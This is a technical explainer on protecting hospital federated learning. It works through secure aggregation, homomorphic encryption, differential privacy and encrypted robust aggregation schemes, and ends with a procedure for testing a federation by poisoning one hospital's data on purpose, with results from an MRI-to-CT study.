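Secure aggregation lets the server learn the sum of the updates but no single update. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017) introduced the best-known version in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*. Each pair of nodes agrees on a random number, called a mask. One node adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it from its own, so the masks cancel when the server adds up the updates.

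Suppose hospitals A, B and C have updates of 0.10, 0.12 and 0.08. They write these in hundredths, as 10, 12 and 8, and do arithmetic modulo 1,000, adding or subtracting 1,000 until each result lies between 0 and 999. A and B share the mask 417, A and C share 862, and B and C share 250.

| Hospital | Update | Calculation | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 + 417 + 862 = 1,289 | 289 |
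| B | 12 | 12 − 417 + 250 = −155 | 845 |
| C | 8 | 8 − 862 − 250 = −1,104 | 896 |

The server adds 289, 845 and 896 to get 2,030, which becomes 30, then divides by three to get the correct average, 0.10. None of the three messages reveals anything alone, because the masks are random and each message could stand for any update. A real model needs a separate mask for every parameter, so each pair of nodes generates a long list of masks from one short shared secret.

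Suppose an attacker takes over hospital C and submits −1.50, or −150 in hundredths. C sends −150 − 862 − 250 = −1,262, which becomes 738. The server's total is 289 + 845 + 738 = 1,872, which becomes 872. Totals of 500 or more stand for negative numbers, so the server reads this as 872 − 1,000 = −128, which is 10 + 12 − 150. The average is −0.43.

The protocol has added the poisoned value correctly, and the server has no more basis for flagging 738 than it had for 896. Honest nodes can clip their updates before masking them, but a compromised hospital can skip that step, and the server can't detect the omission unless the protocol includes extra cryptographic checks.

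### Dropouts and collusion

If C loses its connection after agreeing on the masks but before sending anything, its masks no longer cancel, and the messages from A and B add up to 134 instead of 22. To prepare for this, each node splits its masking secret into shares and gives them to other nodes. With shares from a set number of those nodes, called the threshold, the server can rebuild C's secret, recalculate its masks and subtract them, which leaves 22.

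This repair could let the server read C's update if C was only slow, because its message could arrive after the server had learned its masks. Each node therefore adds a second, private mask and shares the secret for that too. The other nodes help the server remove the private mask of a node that finished, or the pairwise masks of one that dropped out, but never both for the same node.

A dishonest server might try to get both by telling some nodes that C had finished and others that it had dropped out. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (Rajabi and Toorani, 2026) describes a version in which nodes exchange signed messages to detect such contradictions. The paper calls this the malicious setting, but it means a malicious server and explicitly excludes poisoning and backdoors by nodes.

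Small federations are especially vulnerable to collusion. If C gives its masks to the server, the mask that A shares with B still protects A. But if B and C both collude, they can subtract their own updates from the total, leaving A's. No protocol that reveals the exact sum can prevent this. In a federation of two, each hospital can always work out the other's update, so secure aggregation would not have resolved the Swedish authority's concern.

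In larger federations, the 2017 protocol can handle $D$ dropouts and $T$ colluding nodes out of $n$ as long as $n - D > T$, according to *LightSecAgg* (2021). With eight hospitals and two dropouts, that allows up to five colluders. Newer designs save work by having each node share masks with only a few neighbours, which can weaken the protection. In Rajabi and Toorani's ten-node configuration, each node had five neighbours, and any three of them could rebuild its secrets, so a server colluding with three could read that node's update.

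Their protocol also abandoned a round if more than 10% of the nodes dropped out, so a single dropout in a federation of eight would end the round. They did not test dropouts.

The cryptography took little time for Rajabi and Toorani's small model of 60,034 parameters. Over 100 rounds with ten nodes, aggregation took 8.7 seconds, compared with 0.2 seconds without protection. With 70 nodes it took 49 seconds, compared with 814 for the 2017 design. Total running time rose by about 55%, but the logged cryptographic steps account for less than half of that increase. Rajabi and Toorani did not keep the accuracy figures for unprotected training, so we can't tell from their experiment whether protection reduced accuracy. In principle, only the rounding to whole numbers should affect it.

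### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets the server calculate on numbers it can't read. Each node encrypts its update, and the server adds the encrypted versions:

$$\text{Enc}(\Delta_1) + \text{Enc}(\Delta_2) = \text{Enc}(\Delta_1 + \Delta_2)$$

The nodes then decrypt the total. If one drops out, the server simply leaves its update out.

Protection depends on who holds the decryption key. If all the hospitals share one key, any of them could pass it to the server, which could then read everyone's updates. Multiparty homomorphic encryption splits the key so that no single hospital can decrypt anything, but enough key holders must be online to decrypt the total. *Truly privacy-preserving federated analytics for precision medicine with multiparty homomorphic encryption* (Froelicher, Troncoso-Pastoriza and Raisaro, 2021) used this approach to reproduce two published medical studies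 without revealing intermediate results.

Truhn and colleagues ran an influential early test on cancer images, using a method they called somewhat-homomorphically-encrypted federated learning (SHEFL). It encrypts only the aggregation step, because encrypting the training as well would be far too slow. Despite the name, the scheme they describe splits each number into random shares that add up to the original, which makes it closely related to secure aggregation.

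The experiments tested outlining brain tumours on MRI scans and detecting microsatellite instability, a genetic feature of some colorectal cancers that helps doctors decide on immunotherapy. Scores are in percent.

| Task | Separate local models | Plain federated training | SHEFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumours (Dice score) | 66.2 to 78.4 | 81.7 | 80.3 |
| Colorectal cancer, clinical trial patients (AUC) | 70.4 to 74.7 | 78.5 | 79.5 |
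| Colorectal cancer, Yorkshire patients (AUC) | 77.1 to 82.5 | 85.4 | 86.8 |

SHEFL scored higher than every local model, although its lead over the best one was not statistically significant for brain tumours or the Yorkshire patients. Its differences from plain federated training were not significant either, and are probably due to chance, since the encryption preserves the numbers almost exactly. Truhn and colleagues also state in their abstract that SHEFL performs on par with centrally trained models, but their results tables include none.

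Encryption, decryption and encrypted aggregation took less than 1% of the computing time for the brain scans and less than 5% for the colorectal slides. All the experiments ran on one institution's network, so these figures leave out the delays of sending data between hospitals. All the sites used the same key pair, because Truhn and colleagues assumed that the hospitals trusted one another. An attacker who took over one hospital could therefore help the server's operator read the other hospitals' updates, as well as poison the model.

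In a study by Sharma and colleagues, a small neural network reached an AUC of 0.686 with homomorphic encryption, 0.680 with plain FedAvg and 0.672 with central training. Federated training took 17.7 hours with encryption and 10.5 hours without. But each node spent only about 0.02 seconds per round encrypting and decrypting, or 5 seconds over 250 rounds. A version that added noise instead of encrypting was almost as slow as the encrypted one, so most of the delay probably had other causes.

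Message size could be a bigger obstacle. The network had only 66 parameters, yet each encrypted update was about 5.4 megabytes. Encrypting something smaller than a gradient can reduce traffic. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Vision Transformer Learning Leveraging Lightweight Homomorphic Encryption in Medical AI* (2025) describes nodes that send an encrypted summary of 768 numbers for each image. This needed 326 kilobytes per image instead of 9,794, and the model reached 90% accuracy.

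### Protected hardware

A hardware enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a protected area of a processor whose memory the machine's owner can't read. Before sending an update, a hospital checks a signed statement from the processor that identifies the program running in the enclave. The program decrypts and combines the updates there and releases only the new model.

Because the program in the enclave can read individual updates, it can run Krum, the median or any other robust aggregation rule. But the hospitals have to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever wrote the program. Researchers have also repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from enclaves, for example by measuring how long operations take.

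| Protection | Who else can read one hospital's update | If a hospital drops out | If a hospital colludes with the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted connection only | The server | The server continues without it | The server could already read every update |
| Secure aggregation | Nobody | The others help remove its masks; the round fails if too many leave | Updates stay hidden until too many hospitals collude |
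| Homomorphic encryption, one shared key | Any key holder who obtains the encrypted update | The server leaves it out | The server can read every update |
| Homomorphic encryption, split key | Nobody | Decryption fails if too few key holders remain | Updates stay hidden until enough key holders collude |
| Enclave | Only the program inside | The program leaves it out | The server's operator still can't read the others' updates |

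### Which attackers encryption stops

Mutual TLS stops eavesdropping, tampering in transit and impersonation by anyone without a valid certificate. The other techniques protect against a curious server, but they still need authenticated connections. In the three-hospital example, someone who could add 100 to A's masked message would add 1.00 to the total, and the masks would still cancel. A server that could invent nodes would be even more dangerous, because it could add seven fake hospitals to a federation with one real hospital, subtract the fake updates from the total and read the real one.

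None of this stops an attacker who has taken over a genuine hospital. The hospital has a valid certificate and the right keys, so TLS delivers its updates intact and the server accepts them. *SAFELearning* (2021) notes that hiding the updates lets an attacker submit any erroneous parameters. A federation that adopts secure aggregation can no longer use the ordinary versions of the median, Krum and Distance-based Outlier Suppression as defences.

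### Differential privacy and its cost in accuracy

Encryption protects updates but not the finished model, which can itself reveal something about the training records. Differential privacy addresses this by adding calibrated noise. A training method $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set of possible results $O$,

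$$\Pr[M(D) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in O] + \delta$$

A smaller privacy budget, $\varepsilon$, means stronger protection. If we ignore $\delta$, the small probability that the guarantee fails, one patient's record can make a result at most 2.7 times as likely when $\varepsilon$ is 1, and at most about 22,000 times as likely when $\varepsilon$ is 10. The latter is a weak theoretical guarantee, although real attacks may reveal far less than it allows.

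The usual method clips the gradient $g_i$ from each record to a maximum length $\tau$, then adds random noise in proportion to that limit. For a batch of $B$ records, the result is

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\|g_i\|}\right) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2\tau^2 I)\right)$$

where $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. Every training step uses up some of the privacy budget.

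*Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies. Accuracy usually stayed close to normal when $\varepsilon$ was about 10, especially for medical images, but often fell substantially when $\varepsilon$ was about 1. These examples all come from centrally trained models.

| Task | No noise | Weaker privacy | Stronger privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
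| Chest X-rays (AUC) | 90% | 87% (ε = 7.9) | 84% (ε = 0.5) |
| Abdominal CT (AUC) | 99.7% | 99.3% (ε = 8) | 92% (ε = 0.5) |
| Speech disorders (accuracy) | 99% | 95% (ε = 7.5) | 88% (ε = 0.9) |
| Skin images (accuracy) | 69% | 61% (ε = 10) | 43% (ε = 3) |

A federated model can lose more accuracy if each node adds its own noise before sending an update. Averaging reduces independent noise by a factor equal to the square root of the number of nodes, which is 100 for ten thousand heart monitors but only about 2.2 for five hospitals. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Diagnosis in the Internet of Medical Things* warns that the loss can be severe for small nodes and rare diagnoses. Mohammadi and colleagues report that noise can widen gaps in accuracy between groups of patients, though few of the studies they reviewed checked for this.

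Recent federated results vary widely:

- **Breast ultrasound.** Accuracy fell by 10 to 50 percentage points in *Federated Learning with Differential Privacy for Ultrasound Breast Cancer Classification*, which attributes the large drop partly to aggressive noise settings. It cites another method that stayed within 3 to 5 points of training without noise.
- **Brain tumour MRI.** *A federated multimodal deep learning framework for brain tumor classification using MRI* reports accuracy of 95.9% without protection and 92.9% with noise. But accuracy also fell to 94.0% with secure aggregation alone, which should barely change the model, so part of the 3-point loss may be chance.
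- **Cardiovascular risk.** In the study by Sharma and colleagues, noise lowered the neural network's AUC only from 0.680 to 0.657, but the share of future cases it identified fell from 18% to 8%. A simpler model went from 20% to 2%, even with $\varepsilon$ set to 10,000, which guarantees practically nothing.

### When noise and clipping limit poisoning

Differential privacy limits the influence of any one record, including a poisoned one. If an insider can edit records but not the hospital's training software, that software will still clip the gradient from each bad record. This protection weakens quickly as the number of bad records grows. Ignoring $\delta$ again, $m$ poisoned records can make a result up to $e^{m\varepsilon}$ times as likely. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the limit is about 20 for three records, but for the 250 in the earlier planning example it has more than 100 digits. The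 formal guarantee no longer helps against such an attack, though clipping and noise may still make it harder in practice.

An attacker who controls the hospital's software can turn off the clipping and the noise, so the server has to clip the updates itself and add noise to the average. This noise can overwhelm the small parameter changes that make up a weak backdoor, which is why FLAME, one of the filters in the earlier backdoor tests, adds it. But ordinary secure aggregation prevents the server from clipping individual updates.

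Noise can help an attacker. When honest hospitals add it to their updates, those updates spread further apart, so a server that looks for outliers has to tolerate larger deviations from everyone, including the attacker.

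## Screening updates that the server cannot read

With secure aggregation, the server learns only the sum of the updates. In the five-hospital example the sum is −1.09, and the server can't tell whether one hospital sent −1.50 or all five sent about −0.22. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all need the individual values, as do most of the detection methods described earlier.

Homomorphic encryption lets the server calculate on updates it can't read, but screening those updates is still difficult. *Efficient Byzantine-Robust and Provably Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024) notes that almost all privacy methods support only linear operations, such as adding and averaging, whereas robust aggregation rules are often non-linear. Sorting, for example, depends on comparisons. The server can't read the result of a comparison to decide what to do next, so it has to build every comparison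 out of additions and multiplications, which is slow. The designs below avoid or reduce this work, and they differ mainly in who can see the results.

### Lancelot: a key centre that sorts the distances

Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Lancelot*, hand the comparisons to a third party called the key centre, which holds the only decryption key. A later version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *Towards Compute Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning within Fully Homomorphic Encryption*. A round works like this:

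1. Each hospital trains its model, encrypts it and sends it to the server.
2. The server subtracts each pair of encrypted models and squares the differences, which gives an encrypted distance for every pair.
3. The key centre decrypts the distances, sorts them and works out which models the aggregation rule selects.
4. It writes the selection as a mask (a list of ones and zeros), encrypts it and sends it to the server.
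5. The server multiplies the encrypted models by the encrypted mask and adds up the results.
6. The key centre decrypts the total and sends the new model to every hospital.

In the five-hospital example, Krum selects the fourth update, so the mask is 0, 0, 0, 1, 0. Without decrypting anything, the server calculates

$$0(0.10) + 0(0.12) + 0(0.08) + 1(0.11) + 0(-1.50) = 0.11$$

The server never learns which hospital it has selected. The key centre does, and because it also decrypts the total, it can see that the fourth hospital sent 0.11. It doesn't receive the other hospitals' models.

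Jiang and colleagues measured how long this takes per epoch on medical images, comparing it with unencrypted aggregation and with OpenFHE, a standard encryption library.

| Images | Nodes and rule | Parameters | Unencrypted | OpenFHE | Lancelot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon pathology | 10, Krum | 62,006 | 1.4 s | 55 s | 3.5 s |
| Skin | 10, Krum | 21.3 million | 26 s | 11,546 s (3.2 hours) | 545 s (9 minutes) |
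| Blood cells | 50, Multi-Krum | 23.6 million | 38 s | 4.3 days | 4.3 hours |
| Abdominal CT | 100, median selection | 23.6 million | 1 minute | 12 days | 14.4 hours |

The time rises steeply with the number of nodes because Lancelot computes a distance between every pair. Ten hospitals form 45 pairs, and 100 form 4,950. The experiments allowed up to 200 rounds, which would take about 30 hours for the skin model and 120 days for the CT model if each epoch is one round. Lancelot therefore looks practical for ten hospitals but not for a hundred.

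Almost all of the speedup over OpenFHE comes from running the calculations on graphics processors. In a ten-node test on everyday photographs, the processors cut the time from 11,560 to 560 seconds, and the new cryptographic shortcuts then saved only another 12 seconds. A hospital group without graphics processors should expect times much closer to OpenFHE's.

There is less evidence on robustness. In their medical test, Jiang and colleagues used three collections of small benchmark images and had 10% of the nodes flip their labels. The encrypted rules did about as well as the unencrypted ones, which suggests that encryption doesn't change how the rules behave. A subtle attack that defeats Krum would therefore defeat encrypted Krum too. The "median" here selects models by their distances instead of taking the middle value of each parameter, so the guarantees for the usual median don't automatically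 apply.

Other encrypted schemes have also had limited testing on medical data. *Advancing privacy and accuracy with federated learning* (2026) reports accuracy losses of 2% to 5% under heavy poisoning, compared with 15% to 25% for conventional methods, but only one of its three datasets was medical.

Lancelot also depends on the key centre being honest. Anyone who controlled both the key centre and the server could read every update, so a federation would need an organisation independent of the server's operator to run the key centre. One practical benefit of the arrangement is that the key centre sees which hospitals' updates are repeatedly far from the others, so it could ask those hospitals to check their data.

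### What Krum reveals after decryption

Under Krum, the new model that the key centre decrypts and sends to everyone is one hospital's model. In the example, all five hospitals receive 0.11, the value the fourth hospital sent. The other four don't learn whose update it was, but each can rule itself out, and an unusual patient mix might identify the source.

Lancelot with Krum hides updates from the server but reveals more to the other hospitals than FedAvg with secure aggregation, which would give them only an average. Because Krum selects a single hospital's update, an intruder at another hospital could compare the new model with the previous one, recover that exact update, and test whether a particular patient's records helped produce it.

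Jiang and colleagues acknowledge a potential privacy risk once the model is decrypted. They tried two gradient inversion attacks on 100 everyday photographs and generally couldn't reconstruct the originals when Lancelot was in use. But the attacks ran for only 100 steps on a small network, so the results are weak evidence that a medical model would withstand an attacker who could study it for weeks.

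Multi-Krum is safer because it averages several hospitals' models before decryption. With ten hospitals and one bad node, the faster version averages up to seven models. Differential privacy could limit the remaining leakage, but it would reduce accuracy, as described earlier.

### A trimmed mean without a key centre

*SABLE* (Choffrut, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) removes the key centre. The nodes hold the decryption key, and the server computes a trimmed mean for each parameter entirely under encryption.

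Before encrypting an update, each node limits its values to a fixed range and rounds them to a small set of whole numbers. Suppose the range in the five-hospital example is −0.15 to 0.15 and the nodes use four bits, which gives whole numbers from −7 to 7. The updates become 5, 6, 4, 5 and −7. The server compares every pair, drops the highest and lowest values and adds the rest, all without reading them:

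$$4 + 5 + 5 = 14$$

The nodes decrypt 14, divide it by three and convert it back to the original scale. The result is 0.10, close to the exact trimmed mean of 0.097. The nodes do the division because dividing encrypted numbers is impractical.

This output protects privacy better than Krum's because it mixes several hospitals' values. But SABLE must compare every parameter separately, whereas Lancelot needs only one distance per pair of models. With four-bit values, SABLE's time per parameter rose from 3.2 milliseconds with five nodes to 31 milliseconds with 15 nodes. At those rates, a million-parameter model would take about 53 minutes per round with five nodes and 8.5 hours with 15, although the server can divide the work among several processor cores.

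The server can work up to nine times faster by randomly choosing $2f+1$ nodes in each round, where $f$ is the largest number of bad nodes expected. Honest nodes are then always in the majority. With 15 hospitals and $f=2$, though, the server would use only five updates per round, so a hospital with rare cases would contribute to about a third of the rounds.

Choffrut and colleagues assume that bad nodes don't collude with the server and that they encrypt their updates correctly. A fully compromised hospital may violate both assumptions. An intruder there would have the decryption key, and could read all the encrypted updates if they also got copies from the server. The intruder could also skip the step that limits the range, which might make the server's comparisons wrong.

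### Splitting trust between servers

Several designs use two or more servers so that no single operator can read the updates. Chen, Qu and Xu (2024), in *AegisFL*, use two servers and a key centre that issues the keys. They observed that most robust rules rely on a few basic measurements, chiefly the lengths of updates and their inner products (the sum of the products of matching parameters). For updates $a$ and $b$, the squared distance is

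$$\|a-b\|^2 = \|a\|^2 + \|b\|^2 - 2\langle a,b\rangle$$

where $\langle a,b\rangle$ is the inner product. The same measurements also give the angle between two updates. AegisFL packs each update into a polynomial so that one encrypted multiplication produces an inner product. A federation can then change its aggregation rule without redesigning the encryption, which is useful if attackers have adapted to the old rule. AegisFL also hides the finished model from the servers, whereas three of the five earlier systems that Chen and colleagues compared reveal it.

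Qin, Yang and Tang (2025), in *Efficient Byzantine-Robust Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Dimension Compression*, reduce the amount of encrypted work. One server holds a small trusted dataset and compares each update with its own, as in FLTrust. It learns only the length of each update and how closely the directions match. Before the comparison, a random projection compresses each update to $k$ numbers while roughly preserving distances. To keep a distance within a fraction $\gamma$ of its true value, with a probability of failure of at most $p$, it is enough to have

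$$k \ge \frac{4 + 2\ln(1/p)}{\gamma^2}$$

For an error of 10% and a failure probability of 1%, $k$ is about 1,300, whether the model has a million parameters or a billion. The other server combines the full updates, so the compression doesn't make the final model less precise. Compression reduced computation by a factor of 25 to 35 compared with the uncompressed version, and the method withstood up to 40% bad nodes. The two servers must not collude, and the trusted dataset has the limitations described earlier, particularly for rare diseases.

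*PRoVEFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) needs only one honest server out of two or more. The servers jointly create a secret multiplier, $r$, that none of them knows. Each hospital multiplies its update by $r$, encrypts the result and splits it among the servers. The servers calculate the distances and then decrypt them, which requires every server's cooperation. They see the true squared distances multiplied by $r^2$. If $r$ is 7, squared distances of 0.0001 and 2.56 become 0.0049 and 125.44. The order of the distances doesn't change, so Krum makes the same selection.

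This is much faster than comparing encrypted numbers, but it may reveal too much. The multiplier hides the scale of the distances but not their proportions. A server could also work out $r$ by colluding with a hospital, which knows its own update, so Kasyap and colleagues add random noise. But the noise has to be small enough to leave the order unchanged, so two colluding hospitals that sent very different updates could probably still estimate $r$.

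A more direct concern is that the way the servers check one another's calculations could reveal a hospital's update. For every parameter value $u$, the hospital publishes a commitment, $g^u$, where $g$ is a public number. The protocol adds no randomness to these commitments, so if $u$ can take only 65,536 values, anyone can calculate $g^u$ for all of them and find $u$ by looking up the match. A hospital federation should not use the protocol until its designers have added randomness or shown why this attack fails.

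The measured amount of communication depends heavily on the aggregation rule. For a model with 100,000 parameters, Krum needed 0.11 gigabytes with ten nodes and 13 gigabytes with 100, while the trimmed mean needed 0.06 gigabytes and 2.3 gigabytes. On everyday photographs, accuracy stayed near 90% when 40% of the nodes attacked.

In all of these designs, adding servers helps only if independent organisations run them. A single intruder could compromise two servers run by the same IT department.

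### Recognising attacks with an encrypted classifier

In *Robust Federated Learning via Byzantine Filtering over Encrypted Updates*, Bendoukha, Boudguiga and colleagues (2026) train classifiers to recognise bad updates instead of comparing updates with one another. The server first simulates training on public or synthetic data, producing an honest and a malicious update at each stage. A classifier learns to tell them apart using one layer of the network, compressed to 8 or 64 numbers.

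During federated training, the server runs the classifier on each encrypted update to get an encrypted weight, which is close to 1 if the update looks honest and close to 0 if it looks malicious. The server multiplies each update by its weight before averaging. A set number of nodes must then cooperate to decrypt the new model.

The classifier judges each update separately, so it doesn't need an honest majority. Bendoukha and colleagues searched for the best classifier for each type of attack, and the ones they chose distinguished honest from malicious updates with F1 scores of 89% to 94%. They tested these classifiers in federations of ten nodes, five of them malicious. The success rate of a backdoor attack fell from almost 100% to below 25%. Accuracy was about 5 percentage points below the attack-free result for the backdoor and 10 points below it when attackers shuffled labels.

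Each aggregation took 8 to 26 seconds. Refreshing the encrypted model took another 23 to 33 seconds, but the server can do that while the nodes train.

The classifiers learned only known types of attack, so they might miss a new type. None of the tests used medical data, and in two of the four, the classifier and the federation trained on different images from the same collection. A hospital group would need to simulate attacks on its own kind of model and check that the classifier accepts updates from honest hospitals with unusual patients.

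The weights also stay encrypted, so the federation never learns which hospital the classifier has flagged. Nobody would know to inspect a faulty scanner, and an honest but unusual hospital could lose its influence without anyone noticing.

### Proving that an update is small

A hospital can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that its hidden update is within a size limit without revealing anything else about it. Requiring this proof makes clipping enforceable, because a compromised hospital can't produce a valid one for an update that exceeds the limit. With a limit of 0.15 in the five-hospital example, the server would reject −1.50. The most damaging update the attacker could submit would be −0.15, which gives an average of 0.052, the same as ordinary clipping.

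Lansiaux (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Federated Learning with Lattice-Based Hybrid Encryption for Quantum-Resilient Medical AI*, combines size proofs with homomorphic encryption in a protocol called ZKFL-PQ. It also protects connections with encryption meant to resist quantum computers, because an attacker could record medical traffic now and decrypt it decades later. The proof has four steps:

1. The hospital commits to its update, $w$, and to a random mask, $y$. The commitments hide both values but prevent the hospital from changing them later.
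2. A hash function turns the commitments and the size limit, $\tau$, into a challenge number, $c$.
3. The hospital sends $z = y + cw$. The mask hides $w$.
4. The server checks that $z$ matches the commitments and isn't too long.

A very long update makes $z$ too long, so the proof fails.

Lansiaux tested the protocol on 1,000 synthetic samples split among five nodes. Starting in the fourth of ten rounds, one node sent random updates with a length of about 16,500, while honest updates were shorter than 5. Accuracy fell to 23% without the size check and stayed at 100% with it. A length limit of 5 rejected no honest updates, but limits of 1 and 2 rejected 13.6% of them. The protocol took about 2.9 seconds per round, roughly 20 times as long as ordinary training, though creating and checking the proofs took only about a hundredth of a second.

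This attack was easy to catch, and Lansiaux states that the protocol rejects large malicious updates but not subtle poisoning or backdoors. The experiment encrypted only 512 of the model's 108,996 parameters, so the server could read the other 99.5%. A trusted party held the decryption key.

A more serious gap in the proof is that none of the listed checks confirms that the committed update is the one the server later adds to the model. A compromised hospital could prove that a harmless update is small and then send a different one. The size check is also loose, because $z$ must be long enough to accommodate the mask. With these settings, the server accepts a $z$ up to about 5,900 times as long as $\tau$. A larger challenge would make the check stricter, but the mask would need to be longer to keep hiding the update. These problems are specific to this protocol, and a sound size proof would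 avoid them.

Some proofs go further and can show that a node carried out its training correctly, but Bendoukha and colleagues cite one that took up to 100 hours for a network trained on small photographs. Such a proof wouldn't stop data poisoning, because a hospital can train correctly on mislabelled slides.

### Screening small groups, or using an enclave

The server can also run secure aggregation separately within small groups and screen the group averages. Suppose 15 hospitals form five groups of three. If two honest hospitals in one group send 0.10 and 0.12 and an attacker sends −1.50, the group's average is −0.43, which still stands out. If the attacker sends 0.05 instead, the average is 0.09 and looks normal.

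Grouping weakens both robustness and privacy. The median of five group averages can withstand two bad groups, so it is guaranteed to withstand only two bad hospitals, since each could be in a different group. The ordinary median of 15 updates can withstand seven. Each hospital's update is also combined with only two others instead of 14, and if those two hospitals collude with the server, they can work out the third's update. Discarding a group because of one bad hospital also discards two honest hospitals' updates. With only eight hospitals, groups of two would give four averages, and either hospital in a group could reveal the other's update to the server.

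An enclave avoids these compromises because the program inside it can screen each update separately and report which hospital it flags, but privacy then depends on the security of the hardware.

### Choosing between them

Lancelot with Multi-Krum is the most plausible of the encrypted designs for eight hospitals with one compromised, provided they can find an independent key centre. It can average three updates within the limits of the original Multi-Krum proof, and its running time has been measured on medical images. It wouldn't help if shared export software corrupted the data at five of the eight hospitals, so they would still need trusted records for that case.

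The costs below come from different models and machines, so they show the scale of the work and can't be compared directly.

| Method | What it reveals besides the final model | Who must be trusted | Attacks it limits | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lancelot | Distances and the selection, to the key centre; under Krum, the final model is one hospital's, and the key centre knows whose | The key centre, which must not collude with the server | Those that the unencrypted rule limits | 545 seconds per epoch with 10 nodes; 14.4 hours with 100 |
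| SABLE | Nothing, if the key stays safe | Every node that holds the key | Those that a trimmed mean limits | 3 to 31 milliseconds per parameter with 5 to 15 nodes |
| Two servers with compressed updates | Length and direction match, to one server | Both servers not to collude; the trusted records | Those that FLTrust limits; tested with up to 40% bad nodes | 25 to 35 times less computation than without compression |
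| PRoVEFL | Scaled distances; possibly whole updates, through the commitments | At least one server | Those that the chosen rule limits | With Krum, 0.11 gigabytes for 10 nodes and 13 for 100 |
| Encrypted classifier | Nothing, if too few nodes collude to decrypt | The server to follow the protocol; enough nodes not to collude | Known attack types, even from half of the nodes | 8 to 26 seconds per aggregation, plus refreshing |
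| ZKFL-PQ | 99.5% of each update in the experiment | The holder of the decryption key | Very large updates, if the proof covers the update actually sent | About 20 times the ordinary round time |
| Groups of three | Each group's sum | The other two members of the group | Large outliers in a minority of groups | Less tolerance of bad nodes; honest updates lost with bad groups |
| Enclave | Nothing outside the program, if the hardware is secure | The chip's manufacturer and the program's author | Those that the chosen rule limits | Special hardware |

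## Testing a federation by poisoning one hospital on purpose

To measure how much harm one compromised hospital could do, a federation can corrupt a copy of that hospital's data, retrain the model and test it at the other hospitals. The proofs behind aggregation rules assume conditions that real hospitals rarely meet, and most published experiments use standard image collections, so neither can replace a test on data from the federation's own scanners and patients. The test should run on a separate copy of the system so that nobody uses the poisoned model on a patient by mistake.

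### The procedure

1. Train the model on clean data under each aggregation rule the federation is considering. Decide beforehand which round's model counts, and repeat the training with different random starting points to see how much results vary by chance.
2. Write down how much extra error would count as failure at any one hospital. Do this before the first poisoned run, because it is tempting to adjust the limit once the results are in.
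3. Poison one hospital's training data at several strengths, from mild to total, then restore it and move on to the next hospital. Leave all the test cases clean.
4. Train once without each hospital. Poisoning a hospital also takes away its good data, and this run shows how much of the harm comes from that loss alone.
5. Measure the error at every other hospital and at an outside one that takes no part in training.

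With $K$ hospitals, $S$ strengths of poison and $R$ aggregation rules, the clean and poisoned runs number $R(KS+1)$, before any repeats.

The results should keep the price of a robust rule on ordinary days apart from the protection it gives during an attack. Let $e_j$ be the error at hospital $j$ after clean training and $e_j^{(i)}$ the error there when hospital $i$ is poisoned. For any rule,

$$e_j^{(i)}(\text{rule}) - e_j(\text{FedAvg}) = \underbrace{e_j(\text{rule}) - e_j(\text{FedAvg})}_{\text{cost with no attack}} + \underbrace{e_j^{(i)}(\text{rule}) - e_j(\text{rule})}_{\text{damage under attack}}$$

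The federation should also report the damage at the worst-affected hospital, because an average can hide one site where the model has become unsafe.

### Four training centres and an outside test

Raggio and colleagues followed most of this procedure in their July 2026 MRI-to-CT study of 102 patients from five centres. Centres A, B and C were hospitals in the United States, Italy and Germany. The data for centres D and E came from a public collection, and centre E served as the external test set.

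All four training centres took part in each of the 20 rounds, and the researchers used the model from the last round as the final one. They compared FedAvg with the coordinate-wise median. To both they added FedProx, a penalty that discourages each centre's model from drifting far from the shared one during local training.

To poison a centre, they blended each of its MRI and CT volumes with random noise:

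$$x_{\text{poisoned}} = (1-\gamma)\,x + \gamma\, n$$

Here $x$ is the original volume, $n$ is noise with the same mean and spread as $x$, and $\gamma$ is the noise strength, set to 10%, 50% or 100%. At 100%, nothing of the original volume remains.

The table gives the average error in Hounsfield units (HU). In each cell, the number before the slash is for FedAvg and the number after it is for the median.

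| Poisoned centre | A | B | C | D | E (outside) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87 / 89 | 119 / 109 | 95 / 98 | 69 / 74 | 107 / 109 |
| A, 10% | – | 124 / 115 | 94 / 97 | 71 / 76 | 111 / 111 |
| A, 50% | – | 140 / 117 | 107 / 97 | 93 / 81 | 122 / 116 |
| A, 100% | – | 208 / 124 | 215 / 104 | 211 / 92 | 192 / 115 |
| B, 10% | 92 / 88 | – | 94 / 96 | 73 / 75 | 104 / 108 |
| B, 50% | 93 / 88 | – | 100 / 95 | 84 / 72 | 117 / 115 |
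| B, 100% | 183 / 93 | – | 236 / 105 | 249 / 82 | 223 / 111 |
| C, 10% | 95 / 85 | 132 / 110 | – | 79 / 75 | 119 / 109 |
| C, 50% | 139 / 84 | 165 / 110 | – | 144 / 84 | 180 / 119 |
| C, 100% | 504 / 89 | 842 / 118 | – | 683 / 99 | 624 / 124 |
| D, 10% | 95 / 87 | 135 / 113 | 99 / 95 | – | 121 / 109 |
| D, 50% | 186 / 83 | 229 / 110 | 182 / 96 | – | 207 / 114 |
| D, 100% | 765 / 85 | 790 / 123 | 740 / 127 | – | 787 / 131 |

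The table represents 26 training runs. *FedSynthCT-Brain* (Raggio, Skupien and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the same system, reports that 30 rounds took 12 hours and 34 minutes with all the centres simulated on one server. At that speed, 26 runs of 20 rounds would take about nine days, and doing each run five times would take about a month and a half. That is feasible for a hospital group, but long enough that people will want to skip the repeats.

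### What the median costs when nobody attacks

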